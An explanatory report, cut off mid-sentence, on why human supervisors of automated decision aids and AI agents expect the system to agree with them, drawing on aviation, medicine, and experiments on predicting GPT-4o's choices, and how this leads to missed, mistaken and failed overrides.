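# Why human supervisors expect automated decision aids to agree with them, and how this affects overriding

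## What does it mean to supervise an automated decision aid and to override it?

An automated decision aid is a computer system that recommends or makes a decision for which a person remains answerable. Hospitals use them to warn of sepsis, child welfare agencies use them to rank reports of neglect, and air traffic control centres use them to propose ways of keeping aircraft apart. The supervisor is the person who watches the aid and may accept, change or stop what it does. A supervisor overrides the aid by replacing or stopping its decision.

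Organisations keep supervisors in place largely because aids make mistakes. This works only if the supervisor notices a mistake, judges it correctly and has a control that works as intended. Supervision can fail if the supervisor expects that the aid will decide, or has already decided, as they would. Evidence on the strength of this expectation and its effect on overriding comes from policing, air traffic control, medicine, child welfare and the courts, and more recently from people who hand work to AI agents.

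Engineers call the relationship between a human supervisor and an automated aid supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as a process in which a human operator interacts intermittently with a computer, getting feedback from a task and sending commands to it through that computer. Most of the difficulty arises because the interaction is intermittent, so the supervisor sees the task only some of the time and has to rely on some belief about what happens in between.

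A manager who uses a junk-mail filter on a small firm's shared inbox is supervising an automated decision aid. The filter sorts each message as it arrives, and the manager checks the results now and then but is still responsible if an invoice is filtered out and goes unpaid. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides supervision into six functions, and the manager performs all of them: planning (deciding what mail the firm wants to keep out), programming (setting the filter's rules), monitoring (glancing through the junk folder), diagnosing (working out why a supplier's invoice never reached the inbox), intervening (moving the invoice back to the inbox) and learning from experience (looking out for that supplier's mail next month).

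### Aids that recommend and systems that act unless stopped

One email filter might mark a suspicious message and leave it in the inbox until the manager agrees to remove it. Another might move the message to the junk folder and delete it after a few weeks unless somebody retrieves it. Even if both filters recognise junk equally well, a manager who does nothing keeps the message with the first filter and eventually loses it with the second.

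In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods adapt from Sheridan a ten-step scale of ways to divide decisions between a supervisor and a machine. At step one the machine gives no help. At the next three steps it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At step five it carries out the suggestion if the supervisor approves, and at step six it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. At step seven it acts and always reports afterwards, at step eight it reports only on request, and at step nine it reports only if its own rules call for it. At step ten it acts alone and ignores the supervisor. Up to step five, a decision takes effect only if the supervisor makes or approves it. From step six on, it can take effect without any response from the supervisor, and from step seven the supervisor can only reverse it after the machine has acted.

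Aviation distinguishes management by consent, in which the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, from management by exception, in which it can start an action on its own. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time pressure and workload were high or the task was not critical. High time pressure and workload also leave pilots least able to check what the automation is doing.

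The Patriot air-defence missile has both modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, which Cummings and colleagues describe as the usual setting in practice, the operator has about fifteen seconds to reject the computer's decision. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues link these incidents to the automatic mode. They judged fifteen seconds too short to rule out a false target, which the radar was known to show when batteries stood close together, or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

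With AI agents, the supervisor often picks the arrangement. An AI agent is a language-model system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little direction. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let users of its model, Claude, always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but insist on approving each invitation it sends. For long tasks, the user can also approve a whole plan at the start and still step in while the agent works, which is management by consent for the plan and management by exception for the steps. Users who approve requests by reflex are not really managing by consent, and Anthropic introduced this mode partly because users sometimes tune out repeated requests.

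Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports, from Anthropic's own usage data, that experienced users of its coding agent shifted from checking each action toward approving everything automatically. According to Anthropic's summary, which CFA UK reposted, new users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but by watching it work rather than approving each action.

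### Missed, mistaken and failed overrides

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This report uses "override" for both powers. These duties do not yet apply to the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

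Overriding can go wrong in three ways. In a missed override, the system is wrong and the supervisor lets its decision stand. For example, the supplier's invoice stays in the junk folder until the filter deletes it. In a mistaken override, the system is right and the supervisor replaces its decision with a worse one, as when the manager moves a fraudulent invoice out of the junk folder and somebody pays it. In a failed override, the supervisor tries to overrule or stop the system, but the attempt has no effect. For example, the manager marks the supplier as safe, but a rule on the mail provider's server takes precedence over that setting, and the next invoice also goes to junk.

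Deciding when to override is harder than these definitions suggest. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, a departure from what is normal or expected in the process, from an exception, a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is handling it badly or soon will be. Two aircraft on converging courses are an anomaly, but a controller has no reason to step in if their crews have already begun to turn away. A supervisor who waits for more evidence will judge the exception more accurately, but the situation may meanwhile worsen until stepping in is difficult or impossible.

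Suppose an aid decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. The supervisor overrides 60 of its decisions, and these overrides are of three kinds. Twenty override a correct decision. The other 40 are sound because the aid was wrong, but only 35 of them correct the error, and five do not take effect.

| What happened | Cases | Cases that end correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right, decision stands | 880 | 880 |
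| Aid right, supervisor overrides (mistaken override) | 20 | 0 |
| Aid wrong, decision stands (missed override) | 60 | 0 |
| Aid wrong, override corrects the error | 35 | 35 |
| Aid wrong, override does not take effect (failed override) | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 |

Without a supervisor, 900 cases would have ended correctly, so supervision adds 15 correct outcomes. The supervisor is right to override in two out of three overrides, but acts on only 40 of the aid's 100 errors. The 60 missed overrides cause far more wrong outcomes than the other two kinds of mistake combined. They are also the hardest for the supervisor to notice, because the aid was right in 880 of the 940 decisions that the supervisor left alone, or about 94%.

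The example is more favorable than many real settings. It assumes that an override that takes effect also corrects the error, which may not be true when there are more than two options or the supervisor acts late. It also assumes that all five failed overrides were sound. A mistaken override that fails to take effect doesn't harm the outcome, but the failure should still worry anyone who relies on the control.

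In older research, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse", which they say false alarms commonly cause. These terms describe how a person relies on a machine in general, whereas missed and mistaken overrides are outcomes in single cases. Misuse will tend to produce missed overrides and disuse mistaken ones, but even a careful supervisor will have some of each.

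### Assumed agreement

Assumed agreement is the supervisor's unchecked expectation that the system's decision matches, or will match, the supervisor's own. The name is descriptive; it is not an established term of the research literature. "Unchecked" matters in the definition. A manager who has read through the junk folder and would have sorted every message the same way has found agreement, and has no need to assume it. (Even then, the manager and the filter may both be wrong about the same message.)

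Before the system has decided anything, a supervisor may already expect it to choose as they would. The manager thinks an invoice is so plainly not junk that he or she sees no reason to look for one in the junk folder. Psychologists call this way of predicting others' choices from one's own projection, and this report calls it self-projection. The crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 shows what can result. According to Cummings and colleagues, the crew was running late and had accepted an unfamiliar arrival route. The captain typed only the first letter of the next waypoint into the flight computer and took the first entry it offered, trusting that it was the right one, but it was a different waypoint, 132 miles from Cali. The aircraft began a wide turn to the east. The crew knew that they should be flying a straight approach, so they took manual control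 and turned back. The override took effect, but by then the aircraft was so far off course that it hit a mountain, killing all but four of those aboard.

Supervisors can also read agreement into a system's output, or into the lack of any. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 article on nursing, sketches a novice who puts off reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". The novice treats the missing alert as a second opinion in favour of waiting. The software may have scored the relevant signs as harmless, but it may equally have had no rule for them, or nobody may have entered them.

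Supervisors can mistake a plausible answer for agreement, just as they can mistake silence for it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people put less effort into working out an alternative interpretation when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, especially when it comes from a large language model, which writes its answers in ordinary prose. A surgeon who reads the recommendation and finds nothing to object to can count that as agreement, even without having formed a view beforehand for it to agree with.

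Finally, a supervisor who overrules the system may expect its next action to agree with the latest instruction. The manager who marks a supplier as safe and never checks whether the next invoice arrives is assuming this. The expectation keeps the supervisor from discovering that an override has failed, though it does not cause the failure. The danger depends on the system's place on the ten-step scale. At step seven, the system always reports after acting, which can expose the failure, but at step eight the supervisor would have to think to ask.

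A supervisor may hold one of these expectations without the others. For example, a supervisor who reads every recommendation closely and overrules many of them may never confirm that the overrides worked.

### Automation bias, complacency, deference and inattention

Automation bias is one of several established terms close in meaning to assumed agreement. It means relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe the cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error, which experimenters have measured in cockpits and clinics. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation although other information contradicts it. For example, the filter labels a message fraudulent,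 and the manager deletes it even though the sender has just phoned to say it was coming. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when the manager pays a fraudulent invoice that the filter did not flag.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, finds three elements common to most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than is suitable, and performs worse as a result. Checking rarely is therefore not complacent in itself, and a manager who opens the junk folder once a month may be checking enough if the filter almost never errs and the firm's mail can wait.

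These terms describe how a supervisor uses cues and how often they check, whereas assumed agreement is a belief. Supervisors who expect to agree with a decision may well see little point in checking it, but the belief and the behavior can each occur without the other.

A supervisor who defers to the machine expects it to know better, not to agree, and so may let its decision stand while knowingly disagreeing with it. An inattentive supervisor has no expectation, like the manager who has forgotten that the junk folder exists. Expected agreement, deference and inattention can all lead to the same missed override, and they cannot be distinguished in a log of accepted decisions. Supervisors can also fail to step in for other reasons. Dekker and Woods recount a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let anomalies escalate because they could not tell how intervening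 by hand would interfere with the automatic correction.

Assumed agreement, deference and inattention differ in how the supervisor reacts on learning that the system has decided otherwise. A supervisor who had assumed agreement is surprised and now has a reason to look again. One who defers may give up their own opinion. An inattentive supervisor had no expectation about the decision, so is not surprised, and may not have formed an opinion on the case either. The novice nurse could fit more than one of these descriptions. The nurse assumed agreement if the missing alert seemed to confirm their own half-formed view that the patient could wait, but deferred if they believed that the patient was getting worse and supposed that the software must be right.

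## Do people expect a machine to decide as they would?

Assumed agreement can cause missed overrides only if supervisors expect a system to decide as they would. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict a machine's decisions before seeing them. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, did so with 89 photographs that an image-recognition system had already labelled. For each photograph, 41 participants saw the correct label and a wrong one, and said which they thought the system had picked. They expected the correct label in 73% of trials. The researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the system got wrong, so it had mislabelled 59 of the 89.

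Yang and colleagues interpret this as projection, in which people find such images easy to label and so expect the machine to label them the same way. But a participant who believed that image recognition is usually accurate would have made the same predictions. People who can see the right answer will predict that the machine gives it, whether they expect the machine to agree with them or to be right. Testing which expectation they hold requires questions on which people can reasonably disagree.

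### Predicting what GPT-4o would choose

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, put questions of this kind to 300 people living in the United States. They ran the experiment in January 2025 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant first made nine choices about tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Two were gambles, and one asked how many tokens in 60 days would be worth as much as 150 tokens in 30 days. In four, participants could give part of a sum to a random stranger, who received double the gift in one version and half of it in another. The last two were games. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players always earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the other, each player chose a number, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average won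 a prize.

The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose in the same problems on behalf of a human user. They read the chatbot's instructions, which described the user as busy but did not mention the user's tastes. They earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the researchers did not tell the participants this.

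| Problem | Participants' average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | Closeness | Self-projection slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake out of 100 tokens, 35% chance of tripling it | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Stake out of 200 tokens, 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as much | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
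| Gift out of 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gift out of 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Closeness measures whether the average prediction was nearer to what people chose or to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues divide the prediction's distance from the average human choice by the sum of its distances from that choice and from GPT-4o's. A score of 0 means the prediction matched the average human choice, and 1 means it matched GPT-4o's. For the simple gift out of 100 tokens, the prediction was 4.4 tokens from the human average and 17.3 from GPT-4o's, so closeness is 4.4 divided by 21.7, or 0.20. This is the highest score among the nine problems, which range down to 0.08. He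 and colleagues call this tendency to expect an AI to choose like an average person anthropomorphic projection.

The measure does not account for the direction of the gap. In the first gamble, participants expected the chatbot to stake slightly more than they had, but it staked far less. The gap also depends on the model. He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models. Out of 100 tokens, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89 on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave away none and GPT-4o mini gave away 31. Participants had predicted almost exactly that last figure for "an AI chatbot". So people who expect an AI to behave like an average person will sometimes be right, depending on which product they use.

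Self-projection, the expectation that an AI will choose as one would oneself, is more relevant to supervision. Generous participants expected a more generous chatbot than mean participants did, even though all of them were predicting the same number and the generous ones had no more reason to expect generosity. For each extra token out of 100 that a participant gave, the prediction for the AI rose by 0.35 tokens on average, which is the slope shown in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who cooperated put the chance that the AI would cooperate 15 percentage points higher than people who defected. The slopes for the nine problems ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and all were statistically significant. People's choices in such experiments are somewhat erratic, which lowers the slopes. When He and colleagues corrected for this in the gambling and giving problems, the slopes rose to between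 0.41 and 0.55.

A slope of 1 would mean that people expected the AI to differ from the average exactly as they did, and these slopes are well below that. People's own choices accounted for only 8% to 25% of the variation in their predictions. Most people therefore did not treat the AI as a copy of themselves, though their predictions leaned noticeably toward their own answers.

To check whether participants were just retyping numbers they remembered entering a few minutes earlier, He and colleagues included a tenth prediction, about a gift out of 200 tokens, for which participants had made no choice of their own. Those who had been generous in the other giving problems still expected a more generous AI. Their choices in any one of those problems explained 10% to 18% of the variation in the new prediction, whereas their choices in the gambles explained less than 4%. He and colleagues conclude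 that people project a trait, such as generosity, and not just a particular answer. The test rules out repeating a number, but participants could still have reused a rule, such as giving away a third of the tokens. However, using one's own rule to predict a machine is also a form of self-projection.

Familiarity with AI made little difference. The slope was 0.06 lower among participants who used generative AI at least two days a week, a gap too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Paying subscribers had the same slope as everybody else, and people who had used a text chatbot had a slightly steeper slope than people who never had. None of these groups predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. Using a chatbot to draft emails teaches a person nothing about how it would gamble, and the experiment gave participants no feedback. The result shows that ordinary use does not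 correct self-projection, but leaves open whether practice at predicting a particular system would.

### Projection onto other people

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views or would act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, trace its systematic study to experiments that Ross and colleagues published in 1977. Participants read a short story that ended in a choice, estimated what share of their peers would choose each option, and then said what they would do themselves. In all four stories, those who chose an option gave higher estimates of its popularity than those who rejected it. In 1985, Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect.

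The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected that such estimates are not necessarily false, because one's own view is legitimate evidence about other people's. Suppose two people try a dish without knowing how popular it is, and each starts out thinking that every share of the population from 0% to 100% is equally likely to like it. With only their own taste as a sample, the person who likes the dish should estimate that 67% of people like it, and the person who dislikes it should estimate 33%. Both have reasoned correctly, even though their estimates differ widely. They make a mistake only if they give their own taste more weight than one person's taste deserves, for instance by keeping the same estimates after hearing from twenty other diners.

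He and colleagues repeated their experiment in September 2025 to compare projection onto AI with projection onto people. They asked 300 new participants to predict the average choices of other participants. The slopes ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. The slopes for the AI were between 0.63 and 1.24 times the matching slopes for people, and 0.87 times on average. By this measure, people project onto a chatbot almost as strongly as onto one another. The comparison is rough because the two experiments were eight months apart and the second group was seven years older on average.

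Projection led to much smaller errors when participants were predicting other people. Participants in the September experiment gave away 20 tokens out of 100 on average and predicted that others would give 24. Those in the January experiment were off by 17 tokens when predicting GPT-4o's gift. Dawes's argument helps to explain the difference. People who predict the average of a group they belong to can treat their own choice as a real, if small, sample from that group, but their choice is not a sample of GPT-4o's behavior.

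Some of the projection onto the chatbot could still be reasonable under this argument. A participant might reasonably assume that developers train chatbots to act as a typical person would, and then use their own choice as a clue to what is typical. So a slope above zero doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. But a reasonable expectation can still be wrong, and a supervisor who relies on it may skip a necessary check.

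### Delegating without looking

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out the losses such expectations cause. In the model, a user must make a decision without knowing the details of the problem. For example, a charity might ask the user for a donation. The user knows roughly how effective charities are in general, but would have to read this one's accounts to learn how effective it is.

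The best action is the sum of two numbers, ω and θ. ω represents the facts of the problem, which vary from case to case around an average of zero. θ is how far the user's taste is from the average person's, and the user knows θ. The user's loss from any action is the square of its distance from the best one, so an action that is off by 2 is four times as bad as one that is off by 1.

The user has three options:

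- Act without looking. The user can do no better than choose θ, and on average loses the variance of ω, written σ².
- Look into the problem. This costs the user an amount of attention, c. In the simplest version of the model the user then knows ω exactly and chooses perfectly, so c is the whole loss.
- Delegate to the AI, which costs no attention. The AI knows ω but not the user's taste, so it chooses ω + b, where b is its bias relative to the average person.

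If the AI's bias averages out to zero over many problems, the expected loss from delegating is

b² + θ²

with b² standing for the average of the squared bias. The user, however, believes it to be

r²b² + (1 − ρ)²θ²

Here r is the share of the AI's bias that the user foresees, which the closeness measure estimates, and ρ is the self-projection slope. When r = 1 and ρ = 0, the user judges the AI accurately and the two formulas are the same. With a smaller r or a larger ρ, the user underestimates the loss from delegating. The user then chooses whichever option they expect to produce the smallest loss.

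Take an AI with no bias at all (b = 0) and a user whose taste is 0.8 away from the average. Let the variance of the problems be 1 and the self-projection slope 0.4, which is close to the middle of the measured range. By delegating, the user really loses 0.8², or 0.64. But the user expects the AI to share 40% of that unusual taste, and so expects to lose only (0.6 × 0.8)², or 0.23. Acting without looking would cost 1, so the user never does that. The choice between looking and delegating depends on the attention cost:

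| Attention cost | Better option | What the user does | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | Look | Looks | None |
| Between 0.23 and 0.64 | Look | Delegates | 0.64 minus the attention cost |
| Above 0.64 | Delegate | Delegates | None |

If the effort of looking is equivalent to a loss of 0.30, for example, the user avoids that effort but loses 0.64. The AI worked properly and would have served an average user perfectly. The user's only mistake is overestimating how close the AI's choice will be to their own.

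People with very unusual tastes can avoid this mistake. At a distance of 1.6 from the average, the same user would expect to lose 0.92 by delegating. That seems better than the loss of 1 from acting without looking, so the user delegates whenever the loss from looking would exceed 0.92, and actually loses 2.56. At a distance of 1.7, the mismatch is obvious enough that the user expects to lose 1.04 by delegating, and so never delegates and never loses more than 1.

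A similar jump explains how a better-aligned AI can leave users worse off. Suppose everyone has the same taste but the AI is biased, and users foresee only half of the bias (r = 0.5), which is still much more than participants foresaw with GPT-4o. If the AI is off by 2.1 in every problem, users think it is off by 1.05 and expect to lose 1.05², or 1.10. They would lose only 1 by acting without looking, so nobody delegates. The developer then improves the AI so that it is off by only 1.9. Users now expect to lose 0.90 and start to delegate whenever looking would lose them more than that. In fact they lose 1.9², or 3.61, when they could have acted without looking and lost 1. Users who understood the bias would have refused both versions, so the upgrade would not have hurt them. The AI has to improve much further, until it is off by less than 1, before delegating is better than acting without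 looking. Even then, users who underestimate the bias will sometimes delegate when they should look.

The model covers delegation, where a user either looks at the case and decides alone or leaves the decision to the AI, and nobody reviews the AI's choice. A supervisor considering whether to open a file the aid has already decided similarly weighs the effort of checking against the expected loss from not checking. Self-projection makes that loss seem smaller. The size of this effect in practice is unknown, because He and colleagues measured only predictions and did not let anyone delegate.

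### Expecting the machine to find the same things hard

Supervisors who cannot check everything have to guess where the machine is likely to go wrong. They may check most carefully the cases they would find difficult themselves, which helps only if the machine is also more likely to make mistakes on those cases.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems humans do. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average adult, but it failed about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty. The 911 participants who predicted its performance gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They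 were overconfident about the easy problems, which a supervisor would be least inclined to check.

Another 222 participants predicted how a random person would do. As difficulty rose, their predictions fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. One likely reason, Dreyfuss and Raux found, is that people think machines are better at mathematics in general. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, the slope was nearly the same as for ChatGPT. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people project difficulty onto a machine only half as much as onto a person.

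People also learned from ChatGPT's results as if it were a student. A success raised their confidence more when the problem was hard, and a failure lowered it more when the problem was easy. These inferences make sense for a student but not for ChatGPT 3.5, whose results were unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans.

In a further experiment, feedback did not fully correct the error. Participants assigned 60 problems to either a human or the AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both the easy and the hard problems. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box", only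 15% did. With fewer than 60 people in each group, these percentages are imprecise, but they suggest that a human-like appearance strengthens projection.

Projection can also make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might have made, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy, while others were more bizarre. Of the parents who saw the human-like mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over links to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the parents who saw the bizarre mistakes had inferred too much from them. A supervisor who reacts this way might begin to override sound decisions.

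Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference using 18,972 responses across 79 subjects and tasks, from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise their estimate. When the questions were paired at random, people usually kept their original estimates. When they did generalise, they could be badly wrong. For example, people who saw Meta's Llama 2 correctly answer an economics question about saving and spending became more confident that it could do a line of arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

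As in the delegation model, a more capable AI can produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the more capable model answer the advanced questions might reasonably give it every kind of mathematics problem. It would then make more mistakes than the weaker model, which people would use only for arithmetic.

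To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey responses to estimate people's beliefs, then compared these beliefs with how eight language models performed. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who relies on any answer with a better than even chance of being right. It came last for a user who demands 99% confidence, and so treats a wrong answer as 99 times as bad as a missed right one. But the scores at that threshold were close, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the best model at 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking is also based on estimated beliefs rather than actual decisions to rely on a model.

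Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison with people answering chemistry and logic questions. Participants were better at predicting which further questions a person would get right than which ones a language model would. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan suggests that people may improve simply by interacting more with language models. He and colleagues found no sign of such an improvement when they asked people to predict an AI's preferences. An AI's abilities may be easier to learn than its preferences, though, because users sometimes find out that an answer was wrong.

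### Projecting less onto algorithms

However, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box*, found that people project their own understanding of a decision less onto algorithms than onto humans. They asked 400 people to rate how well they understood their own way of judging a defendant's risk of reoffending. Half then rated how well they understood the way a judge does this, and the other half rated how well they understood the way an algorithm does it. The two ratings correlated at 0.76 for the judge and 0.48 for the algorithm.

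Even 0.48 may overstate projection onto the algorithm, because some people give high ratings to everything. Another part of the same experiment provides a better test. Before the ratings, Bonezzi and colleagues told some participants that ordinary people find such judgements easy, and told the rest that people find them very difficult. Those told the task was easy felt they understood the judge better, with an average rating of 4.64 out of 7 against 3.76 for the rest. The two groups' ratings for the algorithm were almost the same, at 3.96 and 3.99 respectively. By this test, people did not project their understanding onto the algorithm.

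This may be consistent with the slopes that He and colleagues found, because the two experiments measured different things. People may admit that they have no idea how an algorithm works and still start from their own answer when they have to predict the algorithm's. Their ignorance may even encourage this. He and colleagues suggest that people fall back on a simple default when a prediction is difficult, and one's own choice is the most obvious default.

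The machines also differed, and a formula that scores defendants seems less like a person than a chatbot that acts for its user. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people project more onto those they see as similar to themselves. In another of their experiments, participants who first wrote down how they differed from a radiologist lost much of their illusion of understanding how radiologists read scans. The "black box" result of Dreyfuss and Raux fits this explanation. A result from He and colleagues fits less well, because participants who agreed that AI decides much as humans do had about the same self-projection slope as those who did not. If similarity matters, a social worker with a numerical risk score should assume less agreement than a user with a conversational agent, but no experiment described here has compared the two directly.

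### From paid predictions to supervision

The participants in all these experiments were members of the public, mostly online, and any bonus for an accurate prediction was small. Dreyfuss and Raux, for example, paid at most 30 cents. Professional supervisors know their field and often work with one aid for years. Expertise does not seem to prevent people from projecting their views onto others. Zubrod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira, which found that lobbyists' and journalists' perceptions of public opinion reflected their own views. But clinicians and controllers regularly see what the aid recommends, which gives them a chance the participants never had to correct their expectations.

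He and colleagues chose problems without a correct answer, which let them separate expected agreement from expected accuracy. Most supervised decisions do have a correct answer. A patient either has sepsis or does not, and a doctor who expects the alarm to agree may just be confident that both will be right. Preferences matter more when a decision involves a trade-off, such as how much risk to accept before removing a child from home. Two competent supervisors with different thresholds could each expect the same aid to share theirs, and at least one of them would be wrong.

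GPT-4o is also an old model now, and the researchers had it choose immediately, without reasoning. He and colleagues accept that newer models may come closer to what people expect on average. They think self-projection will last longer, because people with different preferences will keep making different predictions about the same answer, however good it is. An AI that knew its user well could make some of those predictions come true. Self-projection would then mislead the user only about preferences the AI had not learned.

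The participants never saw GPT-4o's choices and could not change them. Someone who predicted a gift of 30 tokens might have been surprised to see the chatbot give away 49, and might have stopped it. The experiments therefore apply most directly to supervisors who must decide whether to check a system's choices at all, such as those whose systems act first and give reports only on request.

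## Why do supervisors trust an aid that agrees with them?

Supervisors who do look at an aid's decisions can compare them with their own judgement, but often cannot find out which was right. A social worker who closes a report of neglect may never learn whether the child later came to harm. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail cannot see what that person would have done if released. Supervisors can always see whether the aid decided as they would have, and after a few dozen cases this may be the only evidence they have of its quality. If it has nearly always agreed, they may stop comparing and simply assume that it agrees.

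### What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose a person and an aid each choose between two answers, such as whether or not to investigate a report. The person is right with probability a and the aid with probability b. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. When there are only two options, if both are wrong, they gave the same wrong answer.

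If a person is right 70% of the time and an aid is right 90% of the time, both are right in 63% of cases and both are wrong in 3%, so they agree in 66%. When they agree, they are right in 63 cases out of 66, or 95%. That is much better than the person's 70% alone, so the person has good reason to feel reassured. When they disagree, the aid is right in 27 cases out of 34, or 79%.

A supervisor can use agreement to rank aids without learning any outcomes. A supervisor who is right 70% of the time would agree with an aid that is right 90% of the time in 66% of cases, and with one that is right 60% of the time in 54%. The method works less well for less accurate supervisors, and someone who guesses at random learns nothing from it because they agree with every aid half the time. It also makes good aids look worse than they are, because even a perfect aid would agree with the first supervisor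 only 70% of the time.

This reasoning fails if the aid's errors are not independent of the person's. If the person is right in 70% of cases, an aid that makes exactly the same errors agrees 100% of the time and is also right in 70% of cases, so its agreement gives the person no new information. The table compares four aids over 100 cases, 70 of which the person gets right.

| Aid | Cases the aid gets right | Cases where they agree | Share right when they agree | Aid's errors that the person also makes |
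|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90 | 66 | 95% | 3 of 10 |
| Errs only where the person does | 90 | 80 | 88% | 10 of 10 |
| Independent errors | 70 | 58 | 84% | 9 of 30 |
| Makes exactly the person's errors | 70 | 100 | 70% | 30 of 30 |

Someone who judged the aids by agreement alone would choose the last one, although two of the others are far more accurate. The aid in the second row is slightly less likely to be right when it agrees with the person. It is right in 90% of all cases, but in only 88% of those where they agree and in all of those where they disagree.

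Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two options, because two independent judges who are both wrong will usually choose different wrong answers. If there were five options and wrong answers were random, the person and the first aid would be right in about 99% of their agreements. But this extra assurance also disappears if something leads them both to the same wrong answer.

### Trusting advisers without feedback

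Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people use agreement to judge advisers when they have no other information. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After giving an answer and saying how confident they were, participants heard an adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. Each adviser was represented by a photograph of a face and a recorded voice. About half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers. Pescetelli and Yeung measured trust with questionnaires and by how far each adviser shifted participants' confidence.

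In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Some advisers were right 80% of the time and others 60%. Participants trusted the accurate advisers more, and the researchers found no reliable difference between those who got feedback and those who did not. When the researchers analysed the group without feedback alone, accurate advisers shifted its answers more. The group also rated them as more trustworthy, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the results suggest that people can pick out better advisers without feedback, as the formula predicts.

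The second experiment, with another 46 people, varied agreement and accuracy separately by making the advice depend on whether the participant's first answer was right. In ten trials with an adviser, a participant would get about seven right.

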